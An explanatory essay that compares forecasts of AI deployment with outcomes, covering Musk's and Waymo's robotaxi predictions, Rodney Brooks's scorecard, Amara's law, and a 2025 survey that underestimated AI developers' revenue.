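# Why forecasts of AI deployment run too high or too low

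## What deployment forecasts claim and how they are compared with outcomes

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will be in everyday use have been both too optimistic and too cautious. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that by the following year a million cars would be on the road driving so reliably that "no one needs to pay attention". The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted the forecast at the time, and Tesla had still not met it by mid-2026. At the end of 2024 the median forecaster in a survey expected the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion within a year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the actual figure at $30.4 billion.

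A deployment forecast is a dated or quantified claim about when, or how widely, an AI system will be in real use. Musk predicted more deployment, and earlier, than occurred. The survey's respondents predicted too little revenue, even though half of the 421 expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Enthusiasm for the technology therefore cannot by itself explain whether a forecast runs too high or too low.

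### Five levels of claim

A forecast that AI will "do" some job may be about any of five things, and different evidence settles each of them.

- A laboratory capability: what a system can do under test conditions. A test score can settle it, or a demonstration that works again and again.
- A product on sale: something a customer can buy or hire, at a known price and in a known place.
- Adoption: the number or share of people or firms that use the system at all. Surveys and usage counts measure this.
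- Integration: use so deep that people reorganise their work around the system.
- An effect on the economy: a change in output, employment or wages across an industry or a country.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan draws a similar sequence from the theory of how innovations spread, running from methods to products, then early adoption, then adaptation. In his example, the method is the large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots. The product is a code editor built on an LLM, and early adoption consists of individuals making simple apps with it. Each step takes time, and careful forecasters date the steps separately. Brooks's 2018 list of forecasts gave three dates for a robot that could find its way around almost any American home: no laboratory demonstration before 2026, no expensive product before 2030 and no affordable one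 before 2035.

Radiology shows how a forecast can do well for a task and badly for the occupation that includes it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that AI would do radiologists' work better than they did within five years, or ten at most, and that people should stop training new ones. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States had instead grown by about 10%. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about diagnosing from images from his prescription to stop training people, which concerned the whole occupation. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time.

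Hinton was partly right on the narrower claim about image analysis. AI reads some scans well, but most radiology models look for a single finding in a single type of image, so someone still has to decide what to look for and choose the right model. Hinton has since said that his forecast concerned image analysis alone, and it is more accurate as a claim about capability than as one about employment. The radiologist headcount is also an imperfect measure of AI's effect, because an ageing population and wider insurance coverage were raising the demand for scans over the same years.

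### Brooks's four time scales

In the essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks argues that many forecasts go wrong because forecasters confuse processes that run at very different speeds.

Research comes first. New ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take far longer. The model of the neuron that became standard in 1960 preceded today's LLMs by about sixty years. Once an idea works in the laboratory, there is often a rush to develop it, with major refinements every six months or so.

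Hype, the second process, is much quicker, though Brooks gives it no fixed length. In his example, no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for "AI agents" in mid-2025, and a year later it was hard to find a bus whose AI advertisements were about anything else.

The next stage is deployment at scale, when a well-engineered product comes into mass use. Brooks allows twenty years or more for software, even though copies cost nothing to make, because firms wait to see how others fare or do not want to change how they work. Development of the free operating system Linux began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Hardware takes longer. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and in 2026 driverless taxis were still a tiny fraction of the cars in San Francisco.

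Reshaping the economy is the slowest of the four. Electrification, air travel and container shipping each took more than fifty years of continuous deployment at scale to do it.

Brooks says people mix up these scales. They hear of a research result, believe the hype about how soon it will matter, and expect the economy to change in one, two or ten years. The mistake is easy to make because the gold rush, with its six-month rhythm, is the only part of the process that outsiders can see as it happens.

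A reader of the essay objected that the cycles are getting shorter, since the car took fifty years to become commonplace but generative AI might need only ten. Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which everyone had made in all the earlier examples, and that there was no reason to expect an exception now. His argument is weak because he describes a real temptation but doesn't measure whether the cycles have shortened. Their lengths also depend on the starting date chosen. Counting from 1991, Linux took 21 years to win over Microsoft, yet by Brooks's own account every graduate student in computer science had heard of it within five.

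Some evidence supports the reader's objection. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American businesses using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. That is quick compared with twenty years. But the figure measures adoption, and a firm counts as a user if it has AI in any one business function. Brooks's third scale combines adoption and integration, which may well be moving at different speeds. The objection is still untested for integration and for the economy as a whole.

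### Amara's law

An older rule of thumb, from Roy Amara, president of the forecasting organisation Institute for the Future, is that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978. It also cites a maxim with specific periods, quoted by the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider in 1965, that people overestimate what can happen in one year and underestimate what can happen in five or ten.

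Digitopoly's *Amara’s Law* (2026) gives a sensible economic explanation of the law. It attributes the early disappointment to friction that designers overlook, such as procurement rules, compatibility checks and staff with settled routines. It attributes the later surprise to accumulation, as many firms experiment in parallel and build on one another's results in ways that nobody could have planned. In one of the column's examples, MP3 files solved the engineering problem of compressing music, but turning digital music into the streaming business took two decades and required licensing agreements and workable payment systems.

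As a forecast, though, the law is too vague to score. It doesn't specify when the short run begins or ends, whose expectations count, or how to measure an "effect". For example, the revenue forecast for 2025 looked one year ahead and was too low, which contradicts the law if one year is the short run. But a defender could count from the first computational models of neurons in 1943, call 2025 the long run, and treat the same result as confirmation. Paul Saffo, a forecaster who worked for Amara for more than a decade, told the science writer Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, that Amara thought of it as an observation more than a law.

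Ridley estimated that people expect too much of a new technology over the first ten years, too little over twenty, and about the right amount at fifteen. He also applied the idea to self-driving cars, guessing that after ten years the press would be full of reports of failure and that after another ten the cars would be everywhere, which is specific enough for events to prove wrong.

### Two measures of error

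The natural way to measure the error of a dated forecast is to subtract the forecast year from the year the event happened. A positive number means that the event came late, so the forecast was an over-prediction. If the event has not happened yet, the error so far is only a minimum. Musk's million cars were due by the end of 2020. Brooks noted in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that in July 2026 Tesla's taxis still had human drivers sitting in them or following in a chase car, so the forecast was off by at least five and a half years.

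For a forecast of a quantity, the measure is the ratio of outcome to forecast. A ratio of 1 is a perfect forecast, anything above 1 is an under-prediction and anything below 1 an over-prediction. The revenue forecast gives

30.4 ÷ 16 = 1.9,

so revenue came in at nearly twice the forecast. A ratio needs its horizon stated beside it, because being out by a factor of 1.9 after one year is a much worse miss than being out by the same factor after ten.

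Ratios also mislead when the quantity has a ceiling. The same forecasters expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed test) of programming problems, and the best system reached 80.9%, a ratio of 0.92. Since no score can pass 100%, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.14, whereas revenue has no such limit. The ceiling explains part of the contrast between good benchmark forecasts and bad revenue forecasts, but not all of it. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%, even though the score could have been much higher. One participant who later scored their own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

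A simpler scoring method counts hits and misses. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Grading every forecast on a list avoids the bias towards the ones people remember. But a success rate doesn't show whether the missed forecasts were too high or too low, or by how much, and an explanation of over- and under-prediction has to account for both.

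"No earlier than" forecasts need separate handling, because they are wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. In 2018, Brooks forecast that people would not use cargo on Mars before 2032. He now considers that date wildly optimistic, but still expects to mark the forecast as not wrong when 2032 arrives.

### How the wording decides the verdict

Neither measure works until someone defines the event being forecast, and "driverless" is the standard example. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3 the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the car must bring itself to safety when something goes wrong, though it may work only in a limited area. Level 5 has no such limits. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the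 committee responsible for the standard, describes a robotaxi stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. The taxi is Level 3 if someone in an operations centre steers it past with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025) reproduces the standard's definition of remote driving, under which it "is not driving automation".

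Waymo, the robotaxi company that began inside Google, works in the second way. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, roughly one for every 43. The agents answer requests from the car, which can reject their advice. The frequency of these requests is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven companies. All of them use remote helpers, but none would disclose how often the helpers step in. Tesla told the senator's office that its helpers can also drive a car remotely, at up to 10 miles per hour.

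A forecast of "driverless taxis in a large American city by 2026" is correct only if "driverless" allows remote human advice. In 2018, Brooks used the word more strictly, to mean a car that needs no human help. Brooks has since relaxed the definition to count services like Waymo's when scoring the forecast that fifty big American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. The change makes the forecast easier to refute, but Brooks still expects it to hold.

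A forecast is easier to compare with the outcome when its terms are written down, though written terms can still be ambiguous. In 2022 the programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood bet $10,000, for charity, on whether Level 5 cars would be commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. Carmack bet that they would, and Atwood that they would not. Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* specifies that the car must perform all driving tasks under all conditions short of natural disasters and emergencies, and defines "major cities" as any of the ten most populous in the United States. Carmack would therefore lose if only Level 4 services were available, even if they carried millions of people in all ten cities. The terms also require "zero human attention" during the journey, but leave unclear whether that covers a remote worker as well as the passenger.

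Forecasters can also misread which quantity a question asks for. The revenue question asked for annualised revenue, also called run-rate revenue, which scales a recent period up to a full year. In a fast-growing company that figure is well above the year's actual revenue, so anyone who forecast the actual revenue instead would have guessed too low. This mistake probably accounts for little of the forecast error. Epoch AI checked 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly used the annualised figure, two clearly used the full year's revenue and 22 were unclear.

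A change of wording between forecast and outcome can distort the comparison more. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, asks whether a firm that needs AI to make what it sells and a firm that has only automated its customer service both "use" AI. Until November 2025 the US Census Bureau asked businesses about AI "in producing goods or services", and the share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. Firms forecast their own behaviour well under that question. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% expected in early 2025 to be using AI half a year later, and about the same share was using it at mid-year. The Census Bureau then began asking about AI "in any business function", and the share has been at least 17% since December 2025. Some of that rise may be real growth, and some comes from the new wording.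 A forecast made early in 2025 that 10% of firms would be using AI by the end of the year would look about right under the old wording, but too low by a factor of 1.7 under the new.

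## Self-driving cars and robots: forecasts that ran ahead

During the 2010s, carmakers and technology companies set dates for driverless cars, many of them in 2020 or 2021, but the cars did not arrive by then. Driverless services came later, and by late 2026 they were making more than half a million trips a week in American cities, so the forecasters were right that a car could drive itself but wrong about when. Promises about humanoid robots are more recent, and so far their makers have delivered less.

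### Carmakers and Tesla

Nissan and Ford each committed to a single year, while Musk named a long series of them. His claim about a million robotaxis is the easiest to check because the fleet can now be counted. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it had more than 1,300 vehicles in early December 2026.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Outcome | Error |
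|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, August 2013 | Commercially viable self-driving in several models by 2020 | Nissans on sale in 2020 could steer themselves on motorways, but the driver had to keep watching | At least 5 years |
| Musk, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | Tesla's first taxi rides without a safety monitor came in January 2026, in one city | At least 8 years |
| Ford, August 2016 | A Level 4 car with no steering wheel, built in volume and carrying ride-hailing passengers in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the developer they shared, in October 2022 | Nearly 5 years so far |
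| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | About 1,300 in December 2026 | Nearly 6 years so far; ratio 0.0013 |
| Musk, January 2025 | A paid service without supervision in Austin in June 2025 | The service opened that month with a monitor in the passenger seat; the first unsupervised rides came in January 2026 | 7 months |
| Musk, July 2025 | Driverless ride-hailing for "probably half" of the US population by the end of 2025 | Parts of eight metropolitan areas in November 2026 | Nearly 1 year so far |

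Every year from 2018 to 2024, Musk forecast, in varying terms, that full self-driving would arrive by the end of that year or the next. A forecast that is postponed by a year every year gives almost no information about when the event will happen, and the latest one will look nearly right if it ever does. The seven-month error on the Austin service is therefore weak evidence that Musk had become a better forecaster.

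His larger claims from the same period did worse. The eight areas that Tesla served in November 2026 contain about a tenth of the American population, and the service covers only small parts of most of them. In April 2025 Musk predicted "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" in the second half of 2026, which has a few weeks left. He also said that owners would be able to add their own cars to the robotaxi fleet during 2026, but Tesla has since delayed that to 2027.

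It is hard to determine when Tesla's taxis stopped using supervisors. Some cars in Austin began running without a monitor in January 2026, but in July Brooks was still describing drivers and chase cars. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be operating without supervisors. Using August 2026 instead of January 2026 doubles the error in the January 2025 forecast, from 7 months to 14.

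### Waymo's fleet plans of 2018

Waymo's plans are a better test of forecasting than Musk's, because Waymo had the leading technology and eventually built the service it described. On 31 May 2018, it agreed to buy up to 62,000 Pacifica minivans from Fiat Chrysler. Fox News (2018) reported that Waymo already had 600 and would open a ride-hailing service around Phoenix, with nobody in the driver's seat, before the end of the year. IndustryWeek's *Waymo Adds 62,000 Vehicles for Autonomous Taxi Service* (2018) reported that deliveries would start in late 2018.

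The service opened that December, but with safety drivers. Waymo began offering rides without them to the general public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, so the forecast of a driverless service was too early by a little under two years.

The fleet fell much further short. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) puts it at 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, about 6% of the minivan order alone. This comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall, because the order was for "up to" 62,000 minivans and Waymo could take fewer without breaking its word.

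Waymo's earlier deal with Jaguar Land Rover is easier to judge because it set a time frame. According to Fortune (2018), up to 20,000 electric Jaguars would join the service in its first two years, starting in 2020. In late 2026, Waymo's entire fleet, including other makes, was a fifth of that size. DiMauro reports that the company now plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, about five years after the original target date.

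Waymo's chief executive at the time, John Krafcik, said that 20,000 Jaguars could in theory provide a million trips a day. That works out at

1,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 50 trips per car per day,

or one every 29 minutes around the clock. The research firm Sacra puts Waymo at about 4,000 vehicles and more than 500,000 trips a week in early November 2026, which is roughly 71,000 trips a day and 18 per car. Daily trips were therefore about 14 times fewer than Krafcik's figure. A fleet one-fifth the size accounts for a factor of 5, and the rest, a factor of 2.8, comes from each car doing less than the plan assumed. Krafcik offered the million as a theoretical maximum, but a forecast built on it would have been wrong about utilisation as well as about the number of cars.

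People with nothing to sell also believed in the plans. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) recalls being excited by the minivan deal. He had started reporting on self-driving cars the year before because he thought large-scale commercialisation was close. In January 2025, Lee wrote that the mood of the AI industry felt much like the mood around self-driving in 2018. AI developers' revenue that year was then nearly twice the forecast, so the analogy was misleading on that measure at least.

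### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo was in 14 cities by 2 September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). That count includes cities at different stages of rollout. Denver, San Diego and Tampa were added that day, but Waymo was only gradually admitting people who had signed up. Six weeks later, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could download the app and hail a car.

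Waymo had set itself much larger goals in February. Its *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas and said the company was "laying the groundwork" for service in over 20 more cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. "Laying the groundwork" is too vague to score, but the ride target is precise. *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* (2026) reports a target of more than one million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of the year. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, also reports a target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026.

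In October Waymo had about half of each. To reach a million weekly rides, it would have had to double its total in little over two months, and it had been growing much more slowly than that. By Sacra's figures, weekly paid rides rose from about 200,000 in early 2025 to 450,000 that December. Ten months later they were a little above 500,000. Unless growth sped up sharply in November and December, the target is another over-prediction, with a ratio not far above 0.5 after less than a year.

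California publishes the most detailed figures, and about seven in ten of Waymo's rides take place there. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from the state regulator's data that Waymo completed about 357,000 driverless rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But the September figure was only 8% above the previous peak in April. Rides fell in early summer after Waymo took its cars off the freeways in May, and recovered once the cars began to return at the end of July.

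Meanwhile, Waymo's cars were driving more, but with riders for a smaller share of the miles. Between July and September, 47.9% of their miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new territory, or that the freeway pause may have left them badly spread out. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right. If the fleet has outgrown demand, buying more cars will not be enough to get Waymo to a million rides.

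Tesla's driverless service is much smaller than Waymo's but growing quickly. In the week ending 18 October, its cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin with no monitor aboard, 30% more than the week before and slightly more than Waymo's weekly average there in the spring. Musk declared that the race "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week in one city with a Waymo figure several months old. Nationally, Tesla's best week was 558,000 driverless miles, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week between April and June. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still puts a safety driver in every car.

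Amazon's Zoox, which builds a shuttle with no steering wheel or pedals, is at an even earlier stage. It could offer only free rides, in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas, until it won a federal exemption in July 2026. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, and Williams (2026), in *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*, reported the company's first airport service in September.

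### Humanoid robots

Tesla announced its humanoid robot, Optimus, in August 2021 and showed prototypes the following year. In April 2022 Musk said he hoped to have it ready for production in 2023. In April 2026 Tesla was still installing the production lines at its factory in Fremont, California, and had yet to unveil the version it meant to build there. The forecast was at least two years and three months too early. As with self-driving cars, a prototype appeared quickly but the product was late.

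Brooks traces the idea of a humanoid delivery worker to a 2019 film by a large American carmaker and a robot company. In it, a robot climbs out of a van and carries a parcel up three steps to a front door, with a single scooter in its way. Brooks calls the film one of the first pieces of "humanoid robot theater" and says that seven years later, robots are not much closer to doing the job in practice. He also knows of no robot that can reliably do even one of the basic tasks of caring for the elderly, such as helping someone wash or get out of bed.

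Brooks is not a neutral judge, since his own company sells a different kind of robot to warehouses and another company he helped to found has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. The cleaning robots have also given him unusual experience of how untidy homes are. In March 2025 he forecast that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He was more optimistic in 2018, when he thought dexterous robot hands might be generally available as early as 2030.

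### Brooks's record as a sceptic

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review it every year until 2050. Five are about driverless taxis. Here is how those five have fared if a service with remote human help counts as driverless.

| Prediction for the United States | Not before | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A taxi service in a major city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right, though only because Waymo's public launch in October 2020 was in the suburbs of Phoenix |
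| Services covering a wider area, in ten major cities | 2025 | Right: Waymo was in five in 2025 and passed ten in 2026 |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Almost certainly right: Waymo was in 14 in September 2026 |
| A service in a major city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even within a restricted area | 2032 | Wrong by about seven and a half years: Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 |
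| Services on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Undecided |

This record is good compared with the carmakers'. Brooks was also right about electric cars. He predicted that they would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, which offended some readers at the time. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

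However, his record looks better than it should because most of his predictions are "no earlier than" forecasts, which no delay can make wrong. A delay could prove him wrong only where he also gave a latest date. For example, he expected some major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now says that prediction is "in grave danger".

He also sometimes scores himself generously. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts LLMs as fulfilling it. The timing was good, but LLMs are a product of deep learning. More recently, in January 2026, he judged that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service and that nobody except Waymo and Zoox mattered. Nine months later, Tesla's cars were driving half a million miles a week without anyone inside supervising.

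Brooks disputes that he lost the 2032 prediction. His scorecard has a category of "hemming and hawing" for things that look like the event he forecast but depend on human help. He argues that everyone in 2018 was promising cars that drove themselves, and that Waymo's do not quite do that. Passengers can call agents about a fault, other staff send the car instructions when the right action is unclear, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as shutting a door left open.

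His best evidence is the power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but sometimes they first sent a request for staff to confirm the right move. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service in the area. The failure shows that the cars sometimes depended on human help.

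But Brooks's own definitions weaken the defence. In the January scorecard he writes that "self driving" originally meant a car with no driver on board "and without a remote driver offering control inputs". Waymo's staff only advise and the car carries out the manoeuvre, so its service arguably meets that definition. He also sets the objection aside for the fifty-city prediction, and if it is set aside for the 2032 prediction too, that prediction is wrong. If the strict rule applied throughout, no driverless taxi service would count as having opened anywhere, and all five predictions would stand for a reason that has little to do with how fast the services spread.

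The amount of help matters as well, and California's data give part of the answer that the companies would not give Senator Markey's office. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops between July and September in which Waymo's remote team helped a car. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. Many of these stops must have happened while the car was empty. If they were spread evenly over all the miles driven, then for an average ride of 4.25 miles the expected number is

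4.25 × 4.9 ÷ 1,000 = 0.02,

or about one stop in every fifty rides. Any help that the cars received while still moving would come on top of that.

A passenger in San Francisco can choose a destination and will usually get there without the car stopping for help. Brooks predicted in 2018 that this would not happen before 2032, and he should mark that prediction wrong. His economic argument is stronger. He expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether these services make money, and the rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters of 2026.

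### Whether, when or how widely

The optimists of the 2010s were largely right that a car could drive itself. In February, Waymo reported a 90% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles without a driver. The figure is the company's own, but a technology that did not work would not have covered that distance. Musk's repeated, stronger claim that a car would be able to go anywhere with its owner asleep has not yet come true.

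Errors about when a technology will arrive are hard to separate from errors about how widely it will be used. If 62,000 robotaxis are on the road in 2030, one person can say that the 2018 plan was far too big and another that it was merely early. Comparing the delays at different fleet sizes can separate the two errors. If forecasters had only predicted too early a start, a fleet of 20,000 would be as late as the first driverless ride. But Waymo's first public service without safety drivers missed its date by about two years, and the fleet of 20,000 will miss by about five even if the current plan succeeds. Waymo's forecasters were somewhat wrong about the start and much more wrong about the rate of growth afterwards.

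Waymo had 600 minivans in May 2018 and about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, an average increase of around 25% a year, but the Jaguar plan alone required the fleet to more than double every year. Growth has been uneven, and Waymo more than tripled its annual rides in 2025, so a plan that assumes rapid growth isn't absurd. Waymo's current plan assumes a fivefold increase in fourteen months.

Brooks's date for the first service that would pick people up where they liked was more than seven years too late, but he was right about how few cities would have one. A good forecast in 2018 would have added two years to Waymo's date for the first driverless rides and adopted Brooks's view of how slowly they would spread.

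None of this applies to humanoid robots yet, because the long delays with cars came after the first working service. Robots for the home have not reached that point, and forecasts about them could still be wrong about whether the machines will work at all.

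## Chatbots and coding tools: forecasts that fell short

OpenAI expected little of ChatGPT when it released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT had a million users within five days, at least ten times the highest guess.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later told Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by" ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). Business Insider reports that the team expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, the stronger model released the following March. Earlier chatbots had given them little encouragement. A wave of them in 2016 had achieved little, and Meta had withdrawn Galactica for producing inaccurate answers only a week before ChatGPT's launch.

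People who remember a success may exaggerate how surprised they were, and the only source for the betting pool is one employee. But on the day of the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ChatGPT "an early demo" with many limitations and wrote that language interfaces were going to be "a big deal". He was right about language interfaces but didn't foresee that ChatGPT would be the one to catch on.

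OpenAI's later forecast of its own growth was too high. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (The Express Tribune, 2026) puts the deadline in early 2026 and reports that OpenAI announced the milestone on 31 July, counting all its products. OpenAI was thus up to seven months late.

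Growth has since picked up. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had added 200 million active users in two months to reach 1.2 billion. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that more than 100 million of ChatGPT's weekly users now pay. In February, OpenAI had 900 million weekly users, about 59 million of them individual subscribers or paying business users. Since then, weekly users have grown by about a third and paying users by about 70%.

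### The AI Digest survey

The forecast of $16 billion in AI revenue for the end of 2025 comes from a survey run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that most of the 421 respondents came through the organisers' newsletter and social media. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad results. The respondents followed AI closely and expected a great deal of it, so they don't represent the public.

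The organisers asked eleven questions, all of them optional. Seven called for a number at the end of 2025.

| Question | Figure at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified: programming problems | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.92 |
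| Cybench: problems from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.32 |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.21 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.90 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 0.31 |

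Three of the five benchmark forecasts were within 10% of the result, but the FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. People who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast below 24% for the end of 2025, so o3 had beaten it before the year began. Those who answered afterwards guessed somewhat too high. The overall median of 40% was close to the result because it fell between the two groups.

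Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI read their explanations and found that many doubted that companies would publish scores that made their models look dangerous. The organisers had also given respondents an outdated record of 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. The OSWorld result is harder to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

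The remaining four questions concerned OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance of the same for models' ability to act on their own. Both rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rose to high, which the median respondent had given only a 30% chance. Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so this one result is weak evidence that respondents underestimated the risk. The fourth question can't be scored because OpenAI dropped its category, persuasion.

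The forecast of public concern was more than three times the actual level. Some respondents had expected job losses or safety worries to push AI up the list of national problems, but few Americans named it in Gallup's monthly poll.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it. On revenue only 58% did, the lowest share for any question, so respondents were overconfident about revenue as well as guessing too low. Expecting human-level AI soon made little difference to accuracy. Respondents who expected it by 2030 scored slightly worse than the rest on the benchmark questions, but the gap could be due to chance.

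Other forecasters also underestimated revenue. Metaculus' *OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2025) records nine forecasts made in February 2025, with a median of $18.2 billion. The actual figure was above the middle half of their combined forecast, which ran from $13.8 billion to $26.2 billion.

### The stale starting figure

Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself. The organisers gave respondents figures that added up to $4.7 billion: $3.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2024, $1 billion that Anthropic was projected to reach by the end of that year, and $0.1 billion for xAI. By the end of 2024, Epoch AI estimates, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. The starting figure was therefore too low by a factor of

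6.4 ÷ 4.7 = 1.36.

The rest of the error came from growth. The median forecast implied that revenue would multiply by 16 ÷ 4.7 = 3.4 during the year, but it multiplied by 30.4 ÷ 6.4 = 4.75. The growth forecast was too low by a factor of

4.75 ÷ 3.4 = 1.40.

Multiplying 1.36 by 1.40 gives 1.9, the whole error. The stale figure accounts for nearly half of it.

This split assumes that respondents took $4.7 billion as the figure for the end of 2024. The organisers had stated which month OpenAI's revenue figure came from, so a careful respondent could have added four months of growth before forecasting. Many probably didn't, since the explanations Epoch AI read often just extended past growth of two or three times a year. Starting from the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have raised these respondents' forecasts, but only to $19.2 billion even if they assumed revenue would triple.

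Ajeya Cotra, who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence, came third in the whole survey and still expected only about $17 billion.

### Revenue in 2026

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' annualised revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a one-in-five chance of less than $60 billion and a one-in-five chance of more than $300 billion. Cotra described the median as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the December 2025 figure of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion.

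OpenAI and Anthropic alone had a combined revenue run rate of $105 billion by August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). OpenAI accounted for just over $40 billion of the August total. Anthropic then reported a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October. If OpenAI's revenue has not fallen since August, the two companies passed $120 billion with two months of the year left. Cotra's median was therefore too low, but the result is still well within the forecast range.

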